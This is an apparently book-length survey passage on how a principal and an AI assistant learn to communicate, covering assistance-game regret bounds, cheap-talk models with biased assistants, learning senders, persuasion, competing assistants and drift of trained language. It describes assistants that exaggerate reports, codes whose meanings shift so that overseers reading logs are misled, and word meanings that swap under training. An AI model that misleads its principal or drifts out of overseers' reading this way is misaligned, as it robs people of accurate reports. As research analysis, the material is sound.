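With three bundles, anyone can find the best code by trying every combination. With hundreds of acts and dozens of signals, there are too many combinations to try, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no shortcut is fully reliable. Their proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to find the k sets in a collection that together cover the most items. Here the items are goals, and each act is the set of goals it would satisfy. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage is NP-hard, so no fast way to do it is known. So no efficient learning method can guarantee a higher fraction in every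 assistance game, unless a widely held conjecture about computation (RP ≠ NP) is false.

The number follows from the one-signal-at-a-time procedure. If some k acts could together satisfy every goal, then at each step some act satisfies at least 1/k of what remains. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ is left unsatisfied. This limit is a quarter for two signals and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as k grows.

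The 63% guarantee covers only reward, so a person and an assistant can meet it while permanently using the same signal for two goals. As in the urn simulations, a code that merges two of four equally common goals still earns 75%. A perfect code is easy to find with four signals, but the guarantee doesn't ensure one.

### A person who changes rarely and an assistant that adapts quickly

In the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, nature fixes the goals for all T rounds in advance. The assistant sees the reward after each round, but only the person can work out what another response would have earned.

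The measure of success is assistance regret. It compares the pair's earnings with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned on the same goals:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned).

With α set to 1 − 1/e, the pair does well if regret grows more slowly than T, since the average shortfall per round then shrinks toward zero. Regret is measured against the best code that the available signals allow, so in the version with two pings and single checks, a pair that failed on 40% of requests would have no regret.

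In this method, the person keeps a plan for both parties, updates it using the goals that have come up so far, and carries out one half of it. The assistant never sees the plan. It runs a separate trial-and-error learner for each signal, which looks for the act that currently works best.

In the pair that reached 80%, the assistant runs the server bundle on one ping and the display bundle on two. If the person switches to the perfect code, one ping means layout or speed, but the assistant still runs the server bundle, which helps only with speed. Two pings mean security or licensing, and the display bundle helps with neither. The success rate drops to 30% until the assistant finds the new responses, then rises to 100%. Every change of plan causes a similar period of confusion, so the person should change plans rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly.

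The regret bound splits along the same line. Apart from a small allowance for bad luck, regret is at most the sum of two parts:

- the regret that the plan would have if the assistant followed it perfectly
- the assistant's tracking regret, or what it loses while catching up with a target that moves whenever the plan changes

A plan that changes about √T times can keep the first part near √T. An assistant that follows p changes loses about √(Tp), or T^¾ when p is √T. These rates leave out logarithms and the numbers of signals and acts. The average shortfall then shrinks so slowly that cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

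The planner in this proof does not account for the assistant's current habits, and in the example this lowers the success rate during the change. If the person had used two pings for layout or speed and one ping for security or licensing, the success rate would have stayed at 80% during the change, and the assistant would have had only one response to correct.

### Agreeing beforehand on how to announce a change

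The pair can learn much faster if they agree beforehand on a codebook that gives every rule the assistant might follow its own string of signals, and on a random string that announces a change of rule. When the plan changes, the person sends the announcement and then the string for the new rule, and the assistant adopts that rule immediately.

With two signals and three bundles there are nine possible rules, so a sequence of four signals is enough to name one. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the announcement is 20 signals long, which keeps the chance of it appearing by accident among ordinary requests below one in 1,000. A change of plan therefore takes 24 rounds, during which the signals do not indicate what the current job requires. Anyone reading the log without the codebook would mistake these signals for ordinary requests.

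Each change now takes a nearly fixed number of rounds, so total regret grows at about √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds, down from 10,000 times. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't know whether a pair could do as well without any prior agreement. The agreement only fixes how to announce what a ping means, not the meaning itself. A person whose assistant understands English already has such an agreement and can write "from now on, two pings means security".

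All of this assumes that the goals don't depend on how the pair has behaved. If an adversary can choose each goal after seeing the history, there are games in which no learning method can match the best fixed code. With two signals and three goals that each need their own act, the pair falls short of that code's full score by at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play. The two parties choose independently, so there is always a goal they would get right at most half the time, and the adversary picks that one. A real principal is not an adversary, but their goals may also depend on the history, because people may stop asking for things that an assistant handles badly.

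### Reasoning to a code in one round

Sometimes the two parties can work out a code by reasoning, without any shared history. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a task in which a person and a robot each add one block to a two-block tower. The target is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

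A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to start at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape may start with either block. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is p, a side block raises it to

p / [p + ½(1 − p)] = 2p / (1 + p).

When p is below one third, the result is still below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top, the robot adds a block at the side. Either way the robot builds the tall shape, and a person who wants the wide one can't prevent it. Assuming people are more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes perfectly rational people.

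A pedagogic person chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a pragmatic robot assumes the person is doing this when it interprets their actions. A pedagogic person who wants the tall shape starts by placing a block on top, because this makes the goal clear and loses them nothing. The pragmatic robot therefore concludes that someone who starts at the side wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before.

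This reasoning requires the person to imagine a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot never made mistakes, then with p below one third both starts would lead to the tall shape, and the person would have no reason to prefer either. But suppose p is 20% and the imagined robot makes more mistakes when it is less sure. At the noise level used in the study's plots, it would complete the tall shape about 66% of the time after a side block and 88% after a top block, so starting on top is better for getting the tall shape.

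Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of rules for the whole game if each goal has its own best action and taking that action carries no penalty. They compare the code to a focal point, a solution that people choose because it stands out. The code depends on both parties imagining the same solitary person, and it can fail if the real person doesn't reason this way. The table shows how often the pair builds the right shape if people want the wide one 20% of the time and the robot knows this. A literal person who wants the tall shape starts with either block at random.

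| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |

Critics had warned that pragmatic robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people, and the top row supports this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot at least gives the person control over the result, and the wide shape does become available to anyone who starts at the side. The person can also safely start teaching before the robot becomes pragmatic, since teaching a literal robot does no harm. A robot that becomes pragmatic before the person starts teaching does worse.

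The result doesn't cover the example with two pings, because four goals can't each have their own signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave cases where one action is best for several goals to future work.

### When the robot already has a code

An assistant may also come with a convention that the person has to discover. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022), people steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot inferred which object they wanted. If a notepad lies next to a marker, pushing straight toward the notepad is ambiguous, but aiming past the side farther from the marker is clear. The robot taught this convention by moving the arm the way the person should have pushed. It considered only movements that set the task back by no more than a fixed amount, and chose the one that would have made it most confident about the object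 if the person had entered it on the joystick.

When people explore on their own, their total number of wrong inputs grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions. Jonnavittula and Losey show that the total stays bounded when people copy the robot. They then tested 27 participants, who received no help, written descriptions of the convention, or demonstrations by the robot. Demonstrations worked better than no help in all three object arrangements and better than written descriptions in two. They also worked better than both alternatives for a deliberately unintuitive convention that used small and large side-to-side motions.

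Eight of the nine people who saw demonstrations adapted within one or two tries. The ninth pushed against the robot's movements and never adapted. When the objects moved to a new position and the robot stopped assisting, no group signaled much more clearly than before the training. The participants may have seen no need to exaggerate for a robot that wasn't helping, so we can't tell from the study whether they had learned a general rule.

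### Learning a code without any feedback

The learners described so far either see rewards or reason from a known list of goals. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) asked what an interface could learn without either. Their interface turns a person's commands, such as mouse movements or eye gaze, into actions but never learns what the person is trying to do.

One option is to look for an interface that gives the person's commands as much influence as possible over what happens next. This influence is the mutual information I(x; s′ | s), where x is the command, s is the current situation and s′ is the next one. But influence alone can't distinguish a keyboard's usual layout from one scrambled so that each key types a different letter. As with swapped tags, the same key presses carry as much information in either layout.

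Reddy and colleagues therefore add a second term, I(s; x), which is high when people respond consistently to the same situation. They assume that a confusing interface makes people's commands noisier, as a scrambled keyboard would. The two terms add up to

I(x; s, s′) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′).

The researchers tested this score on about 540,000 logged examples from earlier studies, in which people typed by eye gaze, controlled simulated robots or played a video game. The score predicted task success in four of five settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a live test, 12 people moved a cursor with a mouse whose direction the software had rotated by a random angle. The software tried up to 30 angles per person, searching for those with the highest scores. In under 30 minutes, it found angles that let people reach their targets much faster than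 random ones did, and the rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87.

The search tended to end at one of two settings, the normal mouse or a fully reversed one. People can handle both, because reversing direction is easy to learn. The score eliminated the awkward angles in between but left two opposite codes.

The theory behind the score explains less than it seems to. Suppose a target is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and one key always moves the cursor left while the other always moves it right. With familiar keys, the person always presses the correct one, so I(s; x) is 1 bit. The influence term is 0 because the situation already determines the command. If the keys are swapped and the person errs a quarter of the time, I(s; x) falls to 0.19 bits and the influence term rises to 0.81. The total is still 1 bit because the cursor's movement always reveals which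 key the person pressed.

The total is higher for the familiar keys only when the command can't be inferred with certainty from the outcome. If the software misrecorded a quarter of the movements, for example, the familiar keys would still score 1 bit and the swapped keys about 0.33. Rough estimates from short sessions may have had a similar effect in the mouse study. The correlations are therefore better evidence for the score than the derivation is.

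The score can also penalize good assistance. In one set of logs from the game Lunar Lander, the score had a strong negative correlation with success because the assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. The correlation became positive when Reddy and colleagues measured each command's effect on the end of the game instead of the next moment. So someone using the score has to know how far ahead the person is trying to steer. The method has also learned only small codes. The largest had eight adjustable numbers, and its only user was the study's first author.

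### Does alignment require language?

The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that an AI system's objectives can't be robustly aligned with people's values without linguistic communication. The main argument has three premises:

1. The value alignment problem is a kind of principal-agent problem, which can arise whenever one party acts on another's behalf.
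2. Principal-agent problems are fundamentally about transferring information, and not about conflicting values as such.
3. Language is uniquely able to transfer information in as much detail as anyone needs.

The first premise fits assistance games, but in these games the principal has the private information. Economists usually worry about private information that the agent has, such as its skill or effort.

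LaCroix gives two arguments for the second premise. If the principal had complete information, a contract could make even an agent with different values do what the principal wants. And two parties with identical values can still fail, for example if one thinks of a number and the other has to guess it. LaCroix notes that this guessing game is close to a signaling game, and the failures in assistance games are of the same kind. The contract argument applies less well to AI. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) now holds that misaligned objectives alone can cause the problem in AI systems, because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly.

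Even if the third premise is true, a less capable channel than language might be enough. The block-building robot learns the goal from one action, and the mouse software needs no words. LaCroix can accept these cases, having allowed that simple communication is enough for simple values. LaCroix objects to learning from behavior because many goals could explain the same actions. Pedagogic actions remove that ambiguity in the block task, but only because there are as many useful actions as goals.

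The shared codebook is a harder test because it can convey any rule exactly without being a language. With ten signals and ten acts, there are ten billion possible rules, and a string of ten signals can name each one. No pair could agree on ten billion entries one at a time, but they could agree that the first position gives the response to signal one, the second gives the response to signal two, and so on. The codebook is then compositional, meaning that the parts of a message and their arrangement determine its meaning. LaCroix identifies the same property as the source of language's power. The example suggests that, in practice, detailed instructions need something like compositional structure, which is a much weaker requirement than a natural language.

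LaCroix also argues that asking people what they want is faster than watching them. That is surely true for many goals, but in the joystick study, written instructions taught the convention less well than demonstrations did.

The best evidence for LaCroix's view is that most of these models, including the assistance games, fix the list of possible goals before play begins, so a person who wants something else has no way to signal it. Language lets people describe goals that nobody listed. This supports LaCroix's weaker claim that language is highly valuable for alignment. Whether language is strictly necessary for robust alignment depends on what "robust" means. If it covers only goals too complex for simpler signals, the claim that language is necessary is nearly true by definition.

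In 2024, LaCroix doubted that language models had the necessary linguistic abilities, but allowed that a merely functional understanding might be enough for some problems of missing information. LaCroix doesn't claim that language is sufficient. When the assistant labeled small changes "tested", its principal misunderstood the word even though it was ordinary English.

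## What survives when the assistant's interests differ from the principal's?

An assistant whose interests differ slightly from its principal's can still pass on a lot of information. In equilibrium, it reports only which broad range the truth falls in, and these ranges widen as the interests move apart. Assistants that learn how to signal often pass on more than they would in equilibrium, but their codes keep changing, so a principal who always reads the signals the same way may be misled.

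An assistant's interests here are whatever its training rewards. If its developers penalized it for every missed fault but not for wasting the principal's time, it would treat each change as needing more review than it does.

### Why the assistant reports only ranges

Suppose that each software change deserves some amount of review, from none to a full day, and that all amounts are equally likely. Only the assistant knows the right amount, x. It sends a message, and the principal then chooses a review time y. The principal wants y to equal x, while the assistant wants it to equal x + b, where b is the assistant's bias. Their payoffs are

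principal: −(y − x)²

assistant: −(y − x − b)²

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced this game in 1982. It is the standard model of cheap talk, in which messages affect the players only through the responses they get.

Exact reports can't last in this game. If the principal believed every number, the assistant would add b to it. If the principal learned to subtract b, the assistant would add 2b, and so on. A different vocabulary wouldn't help, because whenever each signal reveals one exact amount, the assistant gains by sending the signal for a change that deserves b more.

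Rough reports can survive because the next signal up may lead to far more review than even the assistant wants. Suppose the principal has only a few responses. The assistant picks the signal whose response is closest to x + b, so cut points divide the values of x into intervals, with one signal for each. The principal does best by responding with the midpoint of the signaled interval.

At a cut point t, the assistant must be indifferent between the two signals, which means that t + b lies halfway between the two responses. If the interval below t has length ℓ and the one above has length ℓ′, the responses are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2, and the halfway point is t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4. So

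ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

With a bias of 1/20, each interval must be 0.2 longer than the one below it, so three intervals that add up to 1 are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 long.

| Signal | Review the change deserves (days) | Principal's response (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

For a change right at the first cut point, the assistant wants 0.18 days, which is halfway between 0.07 and 0.30. Four intervals don't fit because the upper three would be longer than the lowest by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that, in general, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.1 allows two intervals, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which is complete pooling. Economists call this babbling, and it is an equilibrium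 at every bias.

The three-interval code carries 1.40 bits and cuts the principal's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. The assistant's average loss is always the principal's error plus b², because the principal's responses are right on average. That loss is 0.018 with three intervals, but would be only 0.0025 with exact reports that the principal understood. Both parties would therefore prefer exact reporting as a general policy. Exact reporting fails because the assistant can lower its loss on each particular change by exaggerating.

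Learners with a common interest can fall into partial pooling by accident, but the main difference is that they have no reason to abandon a finer code once they agree on one. Suppose the assistant and principal, whose interests differ, agree to split the high signal at 0.73, so that the principal responds with 0.60 to the lower part and 0.87 to the upper part. The assistant now prefers to send the upper signal for anything above 0.68. Once the principal allows for this, the cut moves lower still and starts to push down the cuts beneath it. A code with four intervals isn't stable when interests differ this much, so the cuts keep moving until the assistant no longer uses the lowest signal.

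Incentives also determine which situations share a signal. The widest interval is at the end the assistant is biased toward, so an assistant that wants too much review is precise about small changes and vague about large ones. An assistant that wants too little review would be vague about small changes, and if its bias were the same size, its signal "needs little review" would cover more than half of all changes. That signal is grounded if the principal takes it to mean anything from no review to about half a day of it, but not if the principal takes it to mean a few minutes.

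### What a learning assistant does when interests match

Crawford and Sobel's players work out their best responses. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the sender with a program that uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. In the main model, the receiver knows the sender's current rule and always gives the best response to it, so only the sender learns.

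In the review example, there would be 21 evenly spaced amounts of deserved review and 21 messages. For every amount x and message m, the assistant keeps an estimate Q(x, m) of the payoff from sending m when the right amount is x. After each round it updates the estimate it just used:

new Q(x, m) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, m) + α × payoff.

The simulations set α to 0.05. The full rule also adds a term for future payoffs, which made no qualitative difference. The assistant picks messages with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), so it favors those with higher estimates. The temperature τ starts high, making its choices nearly random, and then falls. Even late in training, the assistant picks about one message in a thousand completely at random.

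Babbling is unstable when the bias is zero. Suppose the assistant sends every message equally often whatever the change, so the principal always reviews for half a day. If the assistant happens to overrate one message for small changes, it sends that message slightly more often for them, and the principal starts spending slightly less time on review after seeing it. This makes the message more rewarding to send for small changes and less rewarding for large ones, so it becomes increasingly tied to small changes.

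The same process rules out many other poor codes. Calvano and colleagues prove that the assistant can end up near an equilibrium code if, and only if, the code meets three conditions:

- a signal that covers two amounts also covers everything between them
- the middle amount shares its signal with no other
- neighboring groups of amounts differ in size by at most one

These conditions guarantee the pair a minimum level of success. Calvano and colleagues measure success as a percentage of the payoff gain from exact reporting over no communication. With 21 amounts, any code the learner settles on must achieve at least 98%, and this minimum rises toward 100% as the scale gets finer. They ran 1,000 simulations from a babbling start, which ended between 98.0% and 99.5%, and 1,000 from full revelation, which ended between 98.5% and 99.7%. No run ended with a complete code, even those that began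 with one.

A code can achieve a payoff of 98% and still lose a lot of information. The worst code that meets the conditions keeps the middle amount and its two neighbors separate, then uses groups of two, three and four amounts on each side. It carries only 2.99 of a possible 4.39 bits, or 68%. The payoff stays high because the merged amounts are close together and a near miss reduces it only slightly. But the largest groups are at the ends of the scale, so a change that deserves a full day of review gets the same signal as one that deserves 0.85 of a day. If something important happens between those values, such as a fault becoming dangerous, this payoff wouldn't reflect it.

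Complete codes break down because the assistant experiments with its messages. Suppose it picks a message at random 10% of the time and otherwise reports exactly. The principal can't tell which messages are random, so it shifts every response a tenth of the way toward half a day. A change that should get 0.10 days then gets 0.14. If the assistant sent the message for 0.05 instead, the change would get 0.095, which is closer to what both parties want. The assistant therefore learns to exaggerate toward the ends of the scale, and amounts near the ends start to share messages. By the time the experiments become rare, the merged code is itself an equilibrium, so the assistant keeps using it. When the exploration temperature fell very slowly, the assistant nearly always left the merged code and found the complete one.

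Calvano and colleagues get similar results when the principal learns too, as long as the principal learns faster than the assistant. They also cite simulations by Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan in which both parties were reinforcement learners and still exchanged a lot of information.

Calvano and colleagues also tried giving each message a natural meaning, either by slightly penalizing the assistant for departing from it or by having some principals always take messages literally. The patterns of communication were similar, but the assistant now settled on the natural vocabulary. A few literal readers may therefore be enough to keep a code readable, at least when messages already have an obvious meaning.

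### Does a code have to be an equilibrium to survive training?

Garrido-Merchán concludes from Crawford and Sobel's result that an informative code that is not an equilibrium "will not survive training, whatever the architecture." The monograph also says that no architecture can exceed the limit on the number of intervals, so a coarse code between learners with partly opposed interests would be the correct outcome rather than a failure of training.

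Calvano and colleagues prove that if their learner settles on a single rule, that rule must be close to an equilibrium. But they also prove that when the bias exceeds a small threshold (0.025 with 21 amounts), the learner never settles on any equilibrium. The interval codes and babbling are both unstable, so the code has to keep changing.

The simulations used biases of 0.1 and 0.2. On a continuous scale, the best equilibrium at either value reveals only which of two intervals contains the amount. The learning assistant revealed every amount below a cutoff almost exactly. For the highest amounts, it used one or more fixed signals, each covering several amounts. On average, both parties did better than in the best equilibrium.

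Below the cutoff, the messages keep changing meaning. The assistant keeps using the message meant for a slightly larger change, until it sends the lowest message only in random experiments. The principal can then learn nothing from that message and responds to it with half a day of review. That response suits changes near the middle of the scale, so the assistant starts using the message for them. A message that once meant "almost no review" now means "about half a day", and the same then happens to the next-lowest message.

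The principal benefits from this only if they know the current code, as the model assumes they do. Someone who last learned the code a month ago, or an overseer who reads old logs with today's definitions, would misread many messages. The channel can therefore be highly informative at every moment without staying grounded in any fixed reading. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a principal who learns more slowly than the assistant would get less information, and that communication might even collapse into babbling, but they haven't tested this.

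Evolutionary models also show communication outside equilibrium. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) describes a game that can be restated in terms of software review. In this version, 40% of changes are faulty. The principal scores 1 for giving a faulty change a full review or a sound change a quick look. The assistant scores 1 whenever there is a full review, 0.8 when a sound change gets a quick look, and 0 when a faulty change gets one.

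| | Assistant's average payoff | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Honest tags that the principal follows | 0.88 | 1 |
| Assistant calls everything faulty and the principal believes it | 1 | 0.4 |
| Principal ignores the tags and always takes a quick look | 0.48 | 0.6 |

Honest tagging is not an equilibrium, because the assistant does better by calling everything faulty. The only equilibria are pooling ones, in which the tags carry no information. Yet in a small population whose members copied successful strategies and rarely tried new ones, perfect signaling prevailed 57% of the time and equilibrium play only 19%. A sender gains 0.40 by moving from pooling to honest tags but only 0.12 by moving from honest tags to exaggeration, so the population enters honest signaling more readily than it leaves. This effect shrinks as the population grows, and in very large populations the tags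 carry no information.

Communication can survive even when interests are completely opposed. In one model of two large populations, senders and receivers keep changing their strategies chaotically in response to each other, and signals carry information some of the time, even though no equilibrium allows it. Huttegger and colleagues also discuss signals that lower the sender's payoff, which can keep senders honest if lying lowers it enough. When the reduction is too small for that, a hybrid equilibrium can exist in which senders are sometimes honest and receivers sometimes ignore them. This equilibrium is dynamically stable, and in simulations far more starting points led to it than to full honesty.

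Their reinforcement-learning results cover only the common-interest case. In 2014 they knew of no results for learners with conflicting interests, but Calvano and colleagues have since produced some.

Garrido-Merchán's statement therefore holds when training converges, and it seems to hold for very large populations in the review game, but it fails as a general rule. Any particular non-equilibrium code may disappear, but another informative one can replace it, and the pair can keep exchanging more information than any equilibrium permits. Equilibrium codes can disappear too, since Calvano's biased learner abandons them. The monograph itself later covers theorems showing that learners who ignore one another's payoffs can't always reach an equilibrium, which is hard to reconcile with so general a claim.

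### Language models as biased advisers

Language models already know a language when they start this game, and they usually haven't been trained to play it. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the sender's role and told them the state, their bias and the payoffs. Four were older models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), and four were reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). The researchers collected 39,569 messages and replaced the receiver with a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages.

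The table compares the information in the messages with the most that equilibrium allows. Both figures are mutual information as a share of the maximum, with the states sorted into 20 bins. They exclude Llama, which broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
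| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as they would in the best equilibrium. They stated the true value plus their own bias. For example, when the true value was 0.50 and the bias was 0.12, they typically reported 0.62. Prompts that stressed honesty and prompts that stressed maximizing the payoff produced almost the same results.

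Despite the title, this isn't good evidence of honesty. If "0.62" reports the state (Lewis's signal-that), it is an exaggeration. It could also be a recommendation of what the receiver should do (his signal-to). Either way, the fitted receiver could subtract the bias, so exaggerating gained the models nothing. A person who took the number at face value would have been off by 0.12, which is exactly the error that the sender's payoff rewards.

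Being vague would also have left the models worse off. When the receiver has already adjusted to the sender, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses about 0.014 on average with full revelation and about 0.050 with the two-interval code. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say their results don't show what these models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

When the prompt said how many intervals the equilibrium code had, the reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have been recalling the formula for the intervals, which is standard. In a further test, the prompt gave an impossibly high number of intervals. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the true intervals instead with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

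The original scoring procedure read only the first number in each message, so it treated the 7 in "Interval 7" and the 0.51 in "the state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as values on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-interval code in 80% of its messages, but the procedure scored them at 0.170, which indicates almost no information. The corrected procedure scored them at 0.540. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the error only by checking the raw text.

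### When the assistant commits to a rule in advance

In cheap talk, the assistant chooses each message after seeing the state. In what economists call persuasion, the sender commits beforehand to a rule for turning states into signals, and the receiver knows the rule. A deployed model with fixed weights is somewhat like such a sender, provided its users can learn how it behaves.

Garrido-Merchán works through the standard example. A judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge would convict no one without evidence and 30% of defendants with full evidence. But the prosecutor can commit to an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. It flags 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge is just willing to convict them all.

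The judge gains nothing from this, because following the investigation gives the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as acquitting everybody. Without the commitment, the prosecutor would flag everyone and the judge would ignore the flags.

An assistant's ability to commit to a reporting rule can also help the principal, depending on how their interests conflict. In the review-time game, the assistant's average loss is the principal's error plus a constant, so an assistant that could commit to a rule would choose to report exactly.

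Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a principal can gain when the assistant commits to the rule that serves it best. In their model, which fits a batch of n software changes, each change is either sound or faulty. The principal wants to classify as many as possible correctly, and the assistant wants as many as possible accepted. Let R₀ be the number that the principal would get right on average without any message. If the assistant uses a rule that is optimal for itself, the principal's average score R satisfies

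R ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

Since the principal can always get at least half right alone, this is at most 3/2 of R₀, and some principals gain nothing. The assistant's advice can remove at most half of the principal's expected errors.

The proof starts by giving each change one point if the principal judges it correctly and another if the principal accepts it. A sound change scores at most 2 and a faulty one at most 1. Summing over n changes and taking expectations gives R ≤ n + P − A, where R is the expected number of correct decisions, P the expected number of sound changes and A the expected number accepted. More acceptances therefore lower the upper bound on correct decisions.

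The assistant can always get a fair number of changes accepted by drawing a second, fictitious batch from the same distribution and showing the principal both batches without saying which is real. The principal considers them equally likely to be real and is willing to accept any change that is sound in at least one of them. The assistant's best rule must do at least as well, which sets a minimum for A. Putting that minimum into the trade-off gives the bound.

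If the changes are independent, the principal gains nothing. The assistant can blur its report on each change separately until the principal is just willing to accept, as the prosecutor does. Correlations make this harder, because a signal that blurs one change may reveal another. Yachbes and Tardos construct an example with six changes and only six possible batches. The principal gets 3.1 changes right without the assistant and 3.9 with the assistant's optimal rule, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. One of the assistant's signals covers two batches that differ only in their last two changes, so it reveals the first four exactly. The largest possible ratio is between 39/31 and 3/2, but its exact value is unknown.

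Learning assistants can find rules of this kind. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, simulated a professor who wants every student hired and a recruiter who wants only the strong third of them. The professor's best rule is to recommend all the strong students and half of the weak ones. The learning professor usually settled on one of two rules. The first recommended every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. The second was nearly the same rule with the signals swapped, so that the absence of a recommendation was the good sign.

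Their second experiment shows that a principal's own information can improve the advice it gets. A receiver collected apples on a grid, and a sender recommended moves. The sender saw the whole grid and preferred diamonds to varying degrees. It first committed to how often it would recommend the receiver's best move rather than its own. In theory, the sender only has to make following its advice as good for the receiver as acting alone, so a receiver that can do well alone should get better advice.

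The results fit this. When the sender valued a diamond at 0.87 and an apple at 0.5, a receiver that saw about a tenth of the grid averaged 11 points and the sender 49. When the receiver saw about half the grid, it averaged 43 and the sender 18. Acting alone, the two receivers would have averaged −21 and 12, so even self-serving advice helped them. Letting the sender charge for its advice generally left the receiver worse off, even when both wanted only apples.

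### Whether competing assistants restore the missing information

A principal might also consult several assistants with different interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this works as well as having one perfectly aligned assistant, even if none of the assistants is well aligned. Its example is a doctor who consults medical models from several drug companies. Each model's objective combines the patient's recovery with a bias toward its own company's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases can cancel out when the objectives are averaged, leaving only the patient's interest.

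Formally, some weighted average of the assistants' payoffs, plus a constant, must stay within ε of the principal's payoff for every act and state. The principal doesn't need to know the weights. The assistants compete by each committing to a conversation rule, and the principal learns all the rules and responds optimally. In every equilibrium, the principal's payoff is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would provide.

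To see why, suppose one assistant switches to the rule that a perfectly aligned assistant would use. The principal could then get the full benefit by listening to that assistant alone. In equilibrium, no assistant gains from such a switch, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise. That average stays within ε of the principal's payoff, so the principal can gain at most 2ε from the switch and must already have had nearly the full benefit.

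This argument requires the switch to have the same effect whichever assistant makes it. That holds if a single aligned assistant could tell the principal the best act, which requires that the assistants share the same information and can express it. Collina and colleagues relax some of these requirements in two other versions, one where the principal makes imperfect choices and one where the principal tests all the assistants and then relies only on the best one.

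The condition on the assistants' interests is the hardest to check. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not shared ones. If every medical model favored drugs over exercise, no weighting would remove that preference. Assistants with opposite interests may not satisfy the theorem's condition either. Suppose one assistant wants every software change accepted and another wants every change sent back. No average of their payoffs depends on whether a change is sound, so it can't match the principal's payoff.

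Collina and colleagues tested the condition by rewording one evaluation prompt 100 times and treating each version's judgments as those of a different imperfect assistant. On ethical scenarios and film ratings, the best weighted mix came much closer to the target than any single version did. But the biases of reworded prompts may cancel out more easily than those of separately trained models. A second test compared people's answers to opinion surveys with those of existing language models, and again a mix of models matched people's answers better than any one model did.

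The guarantee also assumes that the assistants reach an equilibrium. In simulations by Collina and colleagues, assistants that repeatedly switched to their best available rule reached one in simple versions of the competition, and the principal always did at least as well as the theory predicted. Learners like Calvano's, which adjust by trial and error, might not reach an equilibrium, and then the guarantee would not apply.

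## Why does ordinary language drift under training for task success, and what holds it in place?

Ordinary language drifts under training for task success because the reward depends only on the outcome. When two models start out in English and learn together, a change in wording doesn't lower their reward once both have adapted to it, even if it misleads everyone else. Most remedies tie the messages to something that can't adapt along with the pair, such as a reader model trained on human text and then frozen. Another remedy is to train the pair on several tasks that need the same words.

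Most of the evidence comes from experiments between 2019 and 2021 on networks that were tiny by today's standards and whose English was poor from the start. These experiments show how drift happens and what slows it, but their rates of drift don't carry over to current models.

### Changes that cost nothing

Suppose two models play the software-review game with words instead of colored tags. The first writes "accept" or "reject" for each change, and the second sees only that word and either merges the change or sends it back. The pair can score perfectly using the words in their ordinary sense, but it can score just as well if the words swap meanings, so that the first model writes "reject" for every good change and the second merges those changes. The colored tags allowed the same swap, but they had no earlier meaning, whereas anyone who reads the swapped words as ordinary English will be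 wrong about every change.

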